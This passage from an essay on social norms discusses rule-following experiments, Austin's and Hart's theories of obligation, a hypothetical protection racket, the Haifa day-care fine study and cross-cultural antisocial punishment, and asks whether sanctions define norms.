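Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, reduced the task to a single traffic light and ran four sets of experiments with 14,034 participants, mostly American workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each player starts with 20 units of money, worth a dollar in total, and loses one unit per second. She clicks once to move a circle to a red light and again to move it to the finishing line. The light turns green after 12 seconds. The instructions explain that she will earn most by finishing as fast as possible and that she can click whenever she wants. They also state: "The rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green." She plays alone and anonymously, and jumping the light harms nobody and carries no penalty. People who jumped it typically earned 85 cents and people who waited 35 cents, on top of a fixed 50-cent fee.

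Of the 4,970 participants who went straight from the instructions to the task, 70.0 per cent waited. Another 2,762 first had to answer two control questions about what they would earn by following the rule and by breaking it, and 57.8 per cent of them waited. The lower figure is the safer estimate of rule-following, because some people in the first group may not have realised that waiting cost them money.

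Other versions of the experiment gave similar results. In a laboratory at the University of Nottingham, 60.2 per cent of 103 students waited, and in Berlin 52.7 per cent of a sample aged 10 to 20 did. Gächter and colleagues also replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross, and told participants to wait until the cross disappeared. Compliance barely changed, at 59.7 per cent. People also followed rules that didn't involve waiting. *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2018) used a rule to put balls into a blue bucket, although a yellow one paid more. On average 56 per cent obeyed across five countries. *Group identity and peer effects in rule‐following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) used a rule to take a particular arm of a Y-shaped maze, and compliance among the 7,033 participants was again high.

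### Respect for the rule or for other people's opinions?

In the basic experiment, neither self-interest nor concern for others can explain why people follow the rule, because following it costs them money and nobody else gains or loses. Gächter and colleagues conclude that two motives remain. One is intrinsic respect for the rule, by which they mean following it whatever others do or think. The other is a wish to live up to social expectations, which people can feel even when they are alone.

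To measure those expectations, they asked 99 spectators who had never done the task how appropriate most people would think it was to wait or to jump the light. A spectator earned two dollars if her rating matched that of a randomly chosen other spectator, which gave her a reason to report the common view instead of her own. Ninety per cent rated jumping the light as somewhat or very socially inappropriate. A separate group guessed what share of participants had waited, and their median guess was 60 per cent, close to the true figure.

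Participants then chose whether to wait or jump in each of five scenarios, which differed in how many others disapproved of jumping. Their pay depended on their choice in the scenario that matched the result of an earlier study. The share who chose to follow the rule rose from 35.2 per cent when at most a fifth of people disapproved to 56.0 per cent when more than four fifths did. Greater disapproval therefore raised compliance by about 21 percentage points, but compliance with the least disapproval was already nearly two thirds of what it was with the most.

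Nineteen per cent of participants followed the rule in all five scenarios, 29 per cent broke it in all five, and 30 per cent switched from breaking to following once enough people disapproved. The remaining 22 per cent did not move consistently towards following as disapproval rose, which suggests that some were confused or choosing carelessly. But someone choosing at random would follow the rule in all five scenarios only one time in 32, so random choice can't account for the 19 per cent.

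Different participants answered the same question about what others did. Compliance rose from 28.5 per cent when hardly anyone else followed the rule to 56 per cent when most people did, and 20 per cent followed it throughout. Since no one answered both sets of questions, some of those who followed the rule whatever others thought might have given it up if everyone else had. Including a later replication, Gächter and colleagues put the share of unconditional followers at about 23 per cent and treat it as a lower bound on respect for the rule. That holds only if these people would comply whatever others thought and did, which the design doesn't establish.

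Showing people actual violations produced a similar pattern. In another experiment, participants saw up to six other circles, which replayed the moves of earlier players. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker lowered compliance by about eight percentage points. When all six jumped the light, 55 per cent of participants still waited, compared with 77 per cent of those who saw nobody. This gives some support to Popitz's claim that people comply partly because they think violations are rare, but most participants still followed the rule when they saw others break it.

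### How much does punishment add?

The last set of experiments added further reasons to wait, one at a time. In one version, jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Two others kept the donation and added a 10 or 90 per cent chance that a computer would inspect the player's decision and take all her earnings from the task if she had broken the rule. A self-interested player, who gains 50 cents by jumping the light and risks losing 85, should jump if the chance of inspection is below about 59 per cent.

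| Version of the task | Average earnings from jumping the light | Earnings from waiting | Share who waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further reason to wait | 85 cents | 35 cents | 55% |
| Charity loses a dollar | 85 cents | 35 cents | 61% |
| Charity loses a dollar, 10% inspection | 76.5 cents | 35 cents | 62% |
| Charity loses a dollar, 90% inspection | 8.5 cents | 35 cents | 78% |

If everyone were purely self-interested, the values in the last column would be 0, 0, 0 and 100. The weak threat had almost no effect. The strong one raised compliance by about 16 points, deterring roughly two in five of the people who would otherwise have jumped. Severe and nearly certain punishment works, but most people followed the rule without it. The 10 per cent version is the better model for a rule enforced as rarely as morning greetings.

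Both threats came on top of the charity's loss, so the experiment doesn't show what effect either threat would have had on its own. A weak threat might matter more when people have no other reason to comply, or it might matter even less.

*Institutional rules and biased rule enforcement* (Columbus, Feld and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of stating a rule and enforcing it. Its 1,254 participants played a game in which paying into a common fund benefits the group at the contributor's expense. Some groups had a rule about how much to contribute and others had none. Stating the rule had a stronger effect on behaviour than enforcing it. People with a rule held stronger views about what one ought to contribute and kept contributing, while contributions declined in groups without one. Fair enforcement reduced free-riding, but it also made people less likely to contribute everything they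 had. Unlike the traffic-light rule, this one had an obvious purpose, so people may have followed it partly because it showed them how to help the group.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, *Behavioural Responses to Unfair Institutions* (Columbus, Feld and colleagues, 2023), players received 10 points per round and were told to contribute at least 5. A player gained half a point for each point she held back. Under the fair system, she faced a 0.2 probability of an audit, which cost her two points for every point she had fallen short, or 0.4 on average. Cheating still paid on average, yet the audits increased compliance with the minimum. They also discouraged people from giving more than the minimum, and players' beliefs about what others thought appropriate moved in the same direction. Some players may have disliked the risk of a fine, but the shift in beliefs suggests that players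 also learned from the audits how much was expected of them. This is closer to Leibo and colleagues' view of sanctions as information than to the rational-choice view of sanctions as costs.

### Is the experimenter's rule a social norm?

These results count against the theory that people comply only because they fear a penalty. They bear less directly on what a norm is because, as Gibbs pointed out, a definition of norms doesn't have to explain why people conform. A theorist who defines norms by punishment can accept every figure above and say that the traffic-light task contains a rule but no norm. To use the task as a counterexample to the claim that norms require punishment, a critic has to show that waiting at the light is a social norm. That is doubtful, because an experimenter wrote the rule for people who would never meet, and no group had adopted it.

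Gächter and colleagues accept that their result is a kind of "experimenter-demand effect", meaning that people do what they think the researcher wants. They argue that this is what they set out to study, because every rule involves a demand. That is a good answer to the question of whether people follow rules, but a weaker one for social norms, where members of a group make demands of one another. They themselves distinguish rules that an authority sets from norms that emerge as people learn from each other, and leave the comparison to later research.

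Some Mechanical Turk workers may have waited at the light because they feared a sanction. The people who hire them can approve or reject their work, and the study admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 90 per cent, so a cautious worker might have obeyed to protect her record. The Nottingham students had no such record to protect and waited about as often, but the experimenter knew who they were.

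Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026), in *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society*, tested whether obedience to researchers explains compliance, using 8,340 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. Participants watched 20 coins disappear one by one and could stop the loss at any moment by pressing the space bar. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus. Some participants learned nothing about where the rule came from, as in the earlier studies, and 57.8 per cent of them complied. Others learned that another user of the platform had chosen it, and 53.1 per cent of them complied. Compliance was about the same whether that user supported the participant's own party or the opposing one. The small drop when the rule came from another user makes it unlikely that deference to researchers explains most of the compliance, although the experimenter still passed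 the rule on and may have seemed to endorse it.

In a small pilot, Suri and colleagues asked people whether they would set this rule themselves, and only 24.8 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans said yes, which makes the rule look even less like the group's own. Yet most people apparently follow it. One explanation is that they accept a more general norm, roughly that one should follow the rules of whatever one has agreed to take part in. Board games, libraries and swimming pools all depend on such a norm. If that is right, the social norm in the experiments is this general one, not the rule printed on the screen.

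People were ready to judge those who broke the printed rule, which supports calling even that rule a norm. Suri and colleagues also asked participants how often one ought to follow the rule in this task, on a four-step scale from "never" to "always". Each step towards "always" was associated with about 12 points more compliance, even among people with the same beliefs about what others did and thought appropriate. This looks like the normative force that Southwood and Eriksson describe, because people's own view of the rule helped predict their behaviour even after accounting for what they expected from others. However, participants answered the question after the task, so some of those who had waited may have been justifying the money they had lost.

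The same readiness to judge limits what the experiments can show about expected disapproval. Gächter and colleagues removed the sanctions, but a player who jumped the light could still expect people to think badly of what she did, as 90 per cent of the spectators assumed. The basic experiment is therefore not a counterexample to a definition that refers only to other people's opinions. Nor is it one to the dispositional version, since the spectators might have punished a violator if they had had the means. It counts a little more against Pettit's definition, because an anonymous player can't acquire a reputation. The 35.2 per cent who complied when few people disapproved are a more serious problem for definitions based on other people's opinions, although even in that scenario up to a fifth of the others might have disapproved.

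### Habits from enforced settings

Another objection is that participants are free of sanctions only for the few minutes the task lasts. They have learned all their lives, on the road, at school and at work, that people who break rules get into trouble, and they may keep waiting at a red light on a screen out of habit. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov would partly agree, since they think people bring their norms with them from outside the laboratory. Columbus and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had dealt with an impartial sanctioning institution later showed more trust and stronger norms in interactions that nobody regulated.

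The versions with a cross, two buckets or a maze show that the habit isn't specific to traffic lights. But they don't rule out a general habit of following stated rules, and the effect of the control questions fits such a habit quite well. Compliance fell by about 12 points when people had to work out what waiting would cost them, as expected if some had been waiting without thinking. More than half still waited, and they may have been acting on habit too, although they now knew the cost.

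A habit that depends on sanctions should also weaken as people discover that violations go unpunished. Gächter and colleagues had some participants do the task alone three times. Among those who answered the control questions, compliance was 49.8 per cent in the first round, 63.2 per cent in the second and 59.0 per cent in the third, so there was no sign of a decline. However, three rounds are very few, and someone who waits every time never experiences an unpunished violation.

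One set of results looks like decay. The supplement to *Why people follow rules* reports a 2021 run in which only 25 per cent complied, with a rate of 15 per cent among people who said they had done a similar task before and 32 per cent among newcomers. The returning participants may have learned that jumping the light was safe, or people who take the same paid task repeatedly may care more about money to begin with. In addition, 60 per cent of the sample used internet addresses that the researchers suspected of disguising where they were. The researchers concluded that the run was probably too compromised to rely on, so it is weak evidence either way.

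If the habit explanation is nevertheless correct, it would support the causal claim that sanctions sustain norms, and extend it, because punishment in one setting would lead people to follow rules in another. If all enforcement stopped, compliance might decline over years, which no ten-minute experiment could detect. But the habit explanation wouldn't support the constitutive claim. A fine for driving through a red light is a response to dangerous driving, so it can't be what makes it inappropriate to move a circle across a screen too early. If the participants' rule is a norm at all, the fine can at most help explain how they came to care about it.

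## Does a gunman's threat create a norm?

People sometimes follow a rule that nobody enforces, which suggests that norms can exist without sanctions. Robbery suggests that sanctions can also exist without a norm. A man who points a gun at a passer-by and demands her wallet is threatening a severe penalty if she refuses, and she will probably hand it over. Yet few people would conclude that his threat has created a norm of giving him wallets.

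The example comes from a long argument about law. The English legal philosopher John Austin, in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), held that laws are a kind of command. One person commands another when he wishes her to do something, lets her know it, and is able and willing to harm her if she does not. His tone is irrelevant, so even a courteous request is a command if it meets these conditions. The threatened harm is the sanction, and anyone exposed to it is "bound or obliged" by the command and has a duty to obey it. Austin regarded "command", "duty" and "sanction" as names for one complex idea, each emphasizing a different part of it.

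Austin thought that a duty exists wherever there is even "the smallest chance of incurring the smallest evil", and that bigger or likelier penalties only make it stronger. His view avoids the arbitrary threshold that bothered Gibbs, but it implies many more duties. If a man announces that he will scowl at anyone who wears green in front of him, then on Austin's view his neighbours have a duty not to. Austin denied that rewards can create duties, because a promised payment persuades people without binding them. Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, count approval as a sanction too.

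For Austin, a command is a law or rule if it requires or forbids a whole class of acts. A sovereign who orders his subjects to dress in black has made a law, unless the order covers only one particular occasion. The robber's demand concerns one wallet, so it isn't a law. It is still a command, and by Austin's definitions the victim has a duty to obey it.

Austin treated rules that people enforce only by their opinions, such as "the law of honour", as laws merely by analogy. He classed them as "positive morality", along with rules that people without political authority lay down for others in their power. His theory of law is therefore not a theory of social norms. But in the simplest sanction-based definitions of norms, as in his theory, being subject to a requirement consists in being exposed to a penalty.

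### Being obliged and having an obligation

Hart attacked this structure in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his version of the robbery, A tells B to give up his money or be shot. If B pays, we can say that he *was obliged* to, but Hart thinks that saying he *had an obligation* to would misdescribe the situation. The first statement is mainly about B's psychology, that he believed he would be harmed if he kept the money and gave it up to avoid the harm. Hart adds that the harm must be serious compared with the disadvantage of complying, and that there must be reasonable grounds for believing the threat. A threat to pinch B would not oblige him to give up his money. Hart therefore requires more of a threat that obliges someone than Austin requires of one that imposes a duty.

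Facts about B's fears don't show that he had an obligation, and a person can have an obligation without any such fears. Someone who ought to tell the truth still ought to even when he is confident that nobody will find out if he lies. Also, saying that someone "was obliged to report for military service" normally implies that he reported, whereas saying that he "had an obligation to report" leaves open whether he did.

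Austin could agree that fear is irrelevant, because he defined duty by the chance of suffering, not by anyone's beliefs about it. On this predictive theory, saying that people have an obligation means that they are likely to suffer if they disobey. Hart replied with the case of a man who has an obligation to report for military service but has fled the country, or has bribed the police or the court, so that he has no chance of suffering for it. If having an obligation meant being likely to suffer, saying that this man has one would be a contradiction, but people say such things and understand each other.

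This argument works against a prediction about one man but is weaker against a prediction about a group. Officials catch and punish most people who fail to report, and a defender can say that the fugitive's obligation consists in that general pattern. Hart made a similar concession when he said that where officials hardly ever punished offenders, there might be little point in talking about anyone's legal obligations. Leibo and colleagues already define norms at the group level, by conventions of sanctioning that need not reach every person.

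Segatti (2025), in *The Problem with Hart's Habits*, describes another way to save the predictive theory. Threats and punishments form habits, which people keep following without checking whether punishment is still likely. "I have an obligation to do this" could then mean that my group shares a habit of doing it that grew out of threats and actual punishments. On this definition the fugitive still has his obligation, because his compatriots still have the habit.

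Hart's other objection, which he called the fundamental one, does not depend on probabilities. When people accept a rule, they take a breach of it as a *reason* for hostility, and not only as a sign that hostility will follow. Hart illustrates this with an observer who watches a traffic signal and learns that cars usually stop when the light turns red. The observer treats the red light as a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers see it as a signal for them to stop. The people who waited at a red light on a screen, with no prospect of a penalty, apparently saw it as the drivers do, although some may have been acting out of habit.

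In the robbery, B's refusal would explain why A shot him, but neither B nor a bystander would think it justified the shot. Friends might tell B afterwards that he should have handed over his wallet because it wasn't worth dying for, but this is advice about his own interests, and he can reject it by saying that he preferred to take the risk. A queue-jumper doesn't answer the other passengers' complaint by saying that he preferred to risk their glares.

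### The bad man

Hart called the attitude of people who use a rule as a standard for themselves and others the *internal point of view*. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), analyses it as a commitment. Someone who accepts a rule intends to follow it, uses words like "ought" and "wrong" to criticise people who don't, and does not object when others criticise them for breaking it. Shapiro rejects the common reading of the phrase as an insider's point of view, because a member of the group who obeys purely out of fear is also an insider.

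In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes recommended studying the law from the position of a "bad man" who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules but wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. To him, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does certain things. His duty to keep a contract is a prediction that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it, and he sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount.

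Holmes asked his audience to set moral considerations aside only to learn what the law is. He still called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life", and he was neither praising the bad man nor claiming that everyone resembles him. This is sensible advice for lawyers, since a client usually wants to know what the court will do. But it is not a complete account of law, because the bad man's predictions are about people who can't all be bad men in the same sense. A judge deciding whether to fine him can't settle the question by predicting her own decision. Hart complained that predictive theories define out of existence everyone who treats rules as more than signs of possible punishment. The bad man can say "I was obliged to do it" and "they will do that to you if you are caught", but he has no use for "you have an obligation". An AI agent that had learned only which acts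 bring penalties would be in the same position.

People can accept a rule without morally approving of it. Shapiro quotes Hart's list of other possible grounds for acceptance, which include long-term self-interest, tradition and the wish to do as others do, and adds that a judge might apply the law simply to collect her salary. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, allowed that people might accept a rule purely out of fear, superstition or inertia. He also pointed out that the rules which gave masters rights over their slaves were still rules. A group can therefore have wicked norms, so if the robber's demand is not a norm, the reason must be something other than the wickedness of robbery.

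### A racket with a tariff

A single robbery is an easy case for sanction theorists, because most of them require a pattern. In the same essay, Hart imagined a gunman who robs a whole population, whose victims are "accustomed to the racket and habitually surrender to it". He thought law was surely not like this, but he did not describe the racket in any detail.

Suppose a gang has collected money from the forty shops on one street for thirty years. The two corner shops pay £80 every Friday, and the others pay £50. The gang breaks a window for one missed payment and sets a fire for three. Everyone knows these terms, and anyone who buys a shop asks about them. Nobody has missed a payment for years. In a passage that Segatti quotes, Hart described a similar calm under an imaginary monarch, Rex, who rules by threats. After some early trouble, things "have long since settled down".

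The tariff satisfies several of the definitions. It covers a class of acts, so for Austin it is a rule. Because the gang is not sovereign, the tariff belongs to positive morality, as the law of honour does. It also fits Axelrod's definition, because the shopkeepers pay regularly and the gang punishes anyone who doesn't. Anyone who uses these definitions must either accept that the street has a norm of paying the gang or add a further condition. The definitions that Benard describes already include one, that members of the group feel entitled to enforce the rule. Definitions based on other people's opinions also exclude the racket, as long as the shopkeepers fear broken windows rather than damage to their reputations.

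Leibo and colleagues' account is harder to apply because its two definitions of a sanction give different results. The verbal definition requires a sanction to convey approval or disapproval, and the lone robber conveys neither. He wants the money and need not think worse of a victim who refuses. The symbolic definition requires only that socially caused information reverse the order of two probabilities. Suppose the passer-by has a 1 per cent chance of giving a stranger her wallet and a 99 per cent chance of keeping it, and seeing the gun changes these to 95 per cent and 5 per cent. The threat is socially caused and reverses the order, so it is a sanction under this definition.

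One could treat the verbal definition as correct and the symbols as an approximation of it. That handles the lone robber, but it is less clear that it handles the gang, because in this theory convention determines what counts as disapproval. After thirty years, a broken window may be the street's accepted sign of displeasure, and the collectors may well describe late payment as a lack of respect.

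The racket is probably conventional in their sense too. If someone rewrote everybody's memories so that the gang had always charged £80, the collectors would ask for £80 and the shopkeepers would have it ready. The requirement of *generic* scope excludes the racket while it is confined to one street, because norms in this theory govern dealings among strangers, and the shopkeepers and collectors all know one another. But the same custom could spread to every district of a large city. That would not obviously turn a threat into a norm, since each shopkeeper's relation to the gang would be the same as before.

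| Case | Threat or response reverses the choice | Conveys disapproval | Follows precedent among strangers | People affected use it as a standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone robber | Yes | No | No | No |
| Racket on one street | Yes | Arguably | Precedent, but not among strangers | No |
| Racket across a city | Yes | Arguably | Yes | No |
| London bus queue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Leibo and colleagues give a better reply in the text around their definitions. They hold that a large enough share of the whole population must classify behaviour in mutually coherent ways, and that people outside an interaction still judge it and may be moved to sanction. In the city, only the gang treats refusal as an offence, while shoppers and shopkeepers don't, so the racket is not a norm. This seems right, but the formal definition omits this condition. It requires a convention of sanctioning without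 specifying who has to take part.

The gang's threats can also satisfy this condition. Suppose the gang starts burning down a whole row of shops whenever one fails to pay. Shopkeepers now scold a neighbour who is short of money on a Thursday and shun him if he pays late. Most of the street now treats non-payment as punishable, and people outside the gang do much of the punishing. This also fits Hadfield and Weingast's model fairly well, because the gang's tariff settles for the whole group what counts as punishable, and the neighbours enforce it to avoid being punished themselves.

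By this stage, the neighbours think that nobody should put other people's shops at risk. This is probably a norm, but it is not a norm of paying the gang. If one of them found a way to cheat the gang that endangered no one, the others would congratulate him. The neighbours would scold the same people if they believed that the gang deserved its money, so a record of who scolded whom would not show which rule they were enforcing.

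The tariff could also become a norm. Shopkeepers might start to say that a newcomer ought to pay like everyone else, meaning to criticise him rather than warn him. Hart's theory allows for this, since acceptance may rest on fear or inertia, so there will be no sharp boundary between a very old racket and a harsh custom. The tariff may also have been a norm within the gang from the beginning, among forty collectors, say, even while it was a threat to several thousand shopkeepers. A collector who charges £60 and keeps the difference breaks a standard that the other collectors apply to one another.

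Hart gave a reason to think informal norms seldom work like this. In a small society with no officials and members of roughly equal strength, only a minority can obey purely out of fear, because otherwise there would be too little pressure for them to fear. The gang can rule a resentful majority because it is armed and organised. If Hart is right, punishment is better evidence of an accepted rule when many people of similar power carry it out than when a few strong ones do. But his argument leaves out the possibility that people punish only because others would punish them for failing to. Everyone could then be afraid of everyone else without anyone accepting the rule.

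### How much does coercion matter?

Hart himself gave social pressure a large role. He thought people speak of a rule as imposing an obligation when the demand for conformity is insistent and the pressure on those who deviate is great. The pressure need not include physical punishment. It may consist of spoken disapproval or appeals to respect for the rule, or depend heavily on shame and guilt. In the teaching notes *Hart and Austin on obligation* (Pomona College, 2010), the philosopher Michael Green asks how Hart's view differs from Austin's if both rest obligation on enforcement. He thinks there is a subtle difference.

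Hart uses pressure to distinguish rules of obligation from other rules, whereas Austin uses it to explain what being bound is. For Hart, rules of etiquette and correct speech count as rules because people teach them and criticise lapses, but he thinks "obligation" would be a misleading word for taking off one's hat. Strong pressure behind such a rule would make it a rule of obligation. The robber applies strong pressure where there is no rule, so the example bears on social norms generally, not only on the weighty ones that people call obligations. An office's custom of saying good morning may have hardly any pressure behind it, but colleagues can still cite it in a complaint, whereas the robber has no rule to cite.

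Himma gives coercion more weight in *Coercive Enforcement and a Positivist Theory of Legal Obligation* (2012). He argues that citizens' legal obligations consist partly in the law's authorising officials to use force against people who do not comply. The courts may be authorised to punish Hart's fugitive even if they will never catch him, so on this view his obligation survives his escape. Shapiro suggested the objection that officials are justified in using force *because* someone has broken an obligation, so the obligation must come first. Himma replies that the authorisation helps to make the rule binding, and the rule then justifies force in particular cases.

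Himma's reply avoids the circularity, but it assumes that there are officials with the authority to use force, and he explains the officials' own obligations as Hart does, by their acceptance of rules. His reply therefore doesn't support the idea that force alone can create an obligation. On his general account of obligation, the robber's threat doesn't create one either. He holds that a person's own wishes and interests don't normally justify her in ignoring an obligation. The robber appeals only to his victim's interests, so he gives her no reason to pay if she is wearing a bulletproof vest.

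In *Was Austin Right after All?* (2010), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that Hart's distinction between being obliged and having an obligation gives less support than people assume to the idea that obligations can be independent of sanctions. One of his reasons, as Plaxton reports in *The Challenge of the Bad Man* (2012), is that ordinary speakers often use the two expressions interchangeably. Plaxton suspects that some of this is careless speech, but he agrees that a theory of obligation should not rest on conventions of usage.

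This is a fair criticism of Hart's first step, but it does not affect his argument about reasons, which he could make without either expression. People who accept a rule cite the breach when they criticise someone, and the person they criticise often apologises or offers an excuse. A robbery victim who hid a second wallet would not apologise to the robber for it, except out of fear.

Plaxton also notes that Hart was making a claim about the concept of law, and offered no evidence about how many real citizens obey because they accept the rules. Every legal system we know of uses sanctions, and Plaxton thinks it odd for a description of law to leave out something so common. Schauer took up the factual question of why people obey the law in a later book, *The Force of Law*. According to *Coercion and the Law*, a review in The New Rambler, the book draws on economics, sociology and psychology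 as well as philosophy. If most people obey the law largely because the state can force them to, coercion deserves a central place in explaining legal systems, even if we can conceive of a legal system without it.

Hart could accept a good deal of this. He thought a legal system needs sanctions to assure those who comply willingly that others will not take advantage of them, although not as the normal motive for obedience. This is a causal claim about how coercion sustains a legal system. Evidence about police and prisons is also of little use for understanding most social norms. When someone jumps a bus queue in London, there is no official to call on, and the other passengers glare at the queue-jumper.

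### Words and predictions

A theorist who aims only to describe behaviour may think that this discussion misses the point, because she uses "normative" as a technical term for behaviour that a conventional pattern of sanctioning supports, without implying that anybody is really bound. She can call the city-wide racket a norm without suggesting that the shopkeepers owe the gang anything. This usage is consistent, and no counterexample can show that she is wrong to adopt it. Her disagreement with Hart on this point is about vocabulary, as is much of the dispute about whether the robber's victim has a "duty", since Austin had defined the word so that the victim has one.

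Other disagreements don't depend on word choice. Suppose the police arrest the entire gang on a Tuesday. If the shopkeepers paid only out of fear, they will keep their money on Friday. If Segatti is right about habits, a few may put the cash in an envelope before they remember the arrests. Leibo and colleagues would expect something similar, because they think behaviour becomes automatic when people repeat it often enough. A shopkeeper who has paid for thirty years without thinking about fires is not even "obliged" in Hart's psychological sense, but he hasn't accepted the tariff either. If the shopkeepers had accepted it, some would ask where to send the payment, or reproach a neighbour for celebrating.

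Suppose the ten passengers who glare most fiercely at queue-jumpers leave London. The others would presumably go on glaring, because readiness to enforce the rule is spread across the whole population. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations tend to maintain their established norms, since sanctioning encourages compliance and the custom of sanctioning reinforces itself. This is plausible for queues, but much less so for a racket in which all the sanctioning depends on one group that the police can remove. Even a theorist who does not care whether norms bind anyone therefore has a reason to separate the two cases, because losing enforcers would affect them differently.

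She could do so without mentioning acceptance, by counting how many people are ready to punish. But this count would not be enough on the street where the gang burns whole rows of shops, because nearly everyone there is ready to punish. To predict what the neighbours will do when someone cheats the gang safely, she has to know what, if anything, they think he did wrong.

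## Can punishment be regular without a norm behind it?

The protection racket is an invented case, but researchers have also studied real people, in day-care centres and laboratories, who faced or imposed regular penalties although it is doubtful that a matching norm existed. These cases are harder to interpret than a gunman's threat because the people had mixed motives and the researchers could only infer their thoughts.

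### A fine that parents treated as a price

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the child. The parents' contract didn't mention a penalty for lateness. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. These centres added the fines to the monthly bill, which was normally 1,400 shekels. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. In the seventeenth week the six centres dropped the fine.

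| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents knew the centre would notice if they were late, so the fine raised the expected cost of lateness from nothing to 10 shekels. Lateness doubled when it should have fallen, and it stayed high after the fine ended.

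One explanation uses the legal scholar Robert Cooter's (1984) distinction, in *Prices and Sanctions*, between a price, which someone pays to do something permitted, and a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. According to Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a summary on a teaching website, a person's costs jump when she enters the forbidden zone, which doesn't happen with prices. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had regarded the teacher's wait as a kindness they shouldn't exploit, but felt free to buy as much of it as they liked once it had a price. On Coleman's fuller definition, which they cite, a norm exists where other people, and not the person acting, hold the socially recognised right to control the act. This fits the parents' change of view, because a parent who thinks that 10 shekels buys half an hour believes that this right is now his.

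The penalty itself looked like a sanction rather than a price. The notice called it a fine and gave parents' lateness as the reason for it. The cost also jumped at ten minutes past four, as Cooter's distinction predicts for a sanction. Living Economics argues that the fine worked as a price because hardly anyone knew who had been late, the charge came with the monthly bill, and the rate was flat. The first two reasons are plausible. The third is weaker, since babysitters charge by the hour, and Gneezy and Rustichini themselves call a flat rate a very unusual way to price a service.

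If parents did see the fine as a price, the case is a counterexample to the simplest definitions. While the fine was in force, parents still collected about nine children in ten on time, and the centres charged those who didn't. Axelrod's definition requires little more than that. A defender can reply that the fine carried no disapproval and so was not a sanction. This reply works for Leibo and colleagues, because their verbal definition requires disapproval and their symbolic one requires a sanction to make the unwanted act less likely. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that a reliable penalty is not enough to identify a norm, and that one also has to know what people take the penalty to mean.

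Parents may not have seen the fine as a price, however. Gneezy and Rustichini offer a second explanation, in which no norm changes. Parents did not know at first how a manager would react to frequent lateness, and she might have expelled the child. When she introduced a small fine instead, they concluded that she was lenient and that nothing worse would happen. They still believed this after the fine ended, which explains why lateness stayed high. To explain the same fact by norms, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They conclude that their data can't refute either explanation. If the second is right, parents were responding to expected penalties all along, and we can learn little about norms from the case.

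Later results also suggest that the effect depends on circumstances. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, asked online participants how they would behave in the day-care situation. Participants anticipated less lateness when there was a fine, and the study didn't find the expected change in their concern about what others would think. People may misjudge how they would act, so this is not a direct refutation. But lateness also fell when a French city began fining parents at its municipal centres. The city had told parents about the trouble they caused the staff, charged more for longer delays, and kept exclusion as a last resort, so parents could hardly have thought that they were buying a service or that a small charge was the worst that could happen.

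### Punishing people for generosity

People also punish behaviour that benefits them. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports the same game played with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Four players each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common fund. Each token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member, including the giver. If everyone gave everything, each player earned 32 tokens, but each could earn more by keeping some tokens. After seeing what the others had given, a player could pay one token to take three from another member. The groups played ten rounds, and nobody learned who had punished them.

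In every city, some players punished people who had given less than themselves. Some also punished people who had given as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne and most common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, players punished generous members as harshly as free-riders. Average contributions ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens, and players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). In five cities, the option to punish did not significantly raise contributions.

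A defender of sanction-based definitions can argue that these students had no shared convention of punishing generosity, even though an observer who saw only the penalties for high contributions might conclude that they thought it was wrong. The evidence for revenge supports this argument. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished generous members more in the next, and this effect was clearly significant in seven cities. They didn't know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was a high contributor. Players also punished free-riders in all 16 cities, so someone who gave 15 tokens and someone who gave 5 might punish each other. Leibo and colleagues require people to classify behaviour in mutually coherent ways, which these players apparently did not do. The case is therefore not a counterexample to their theory, but it does count against a theory that requires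 only frequent punishment.

Another possibility is that the players shared a norm of not standing out. Herrmann and colleagues mention that some people may want everyone to behave alike, and would therefore punish both unusually high and unusually low contributions. The punishment would then follow a norm, so the case would again fail as a counterexample. But such a norm can't easily explain why players also punished people who had given exactly as much as they had. The explanation may fit other places better. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* tested 1,762 adults from 15 populations and found several populations that were willing to punish "excessive generosity". Where people agree about how much is excessive, they may well have a norm of moderation.

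Antisocial punishment can have motives other than dislike of generosity. A competitive player might spend one token to deduct three from another player just to get ahead. Another might punish someone who gave 12 because he wanted her to give 20. In most cities, antisocial punishment was milder the more its target had given, so Herrmann and colleagues think some players had this second motive. The same deduction could therefore mean that the punisher thought the target gave too much or too little.

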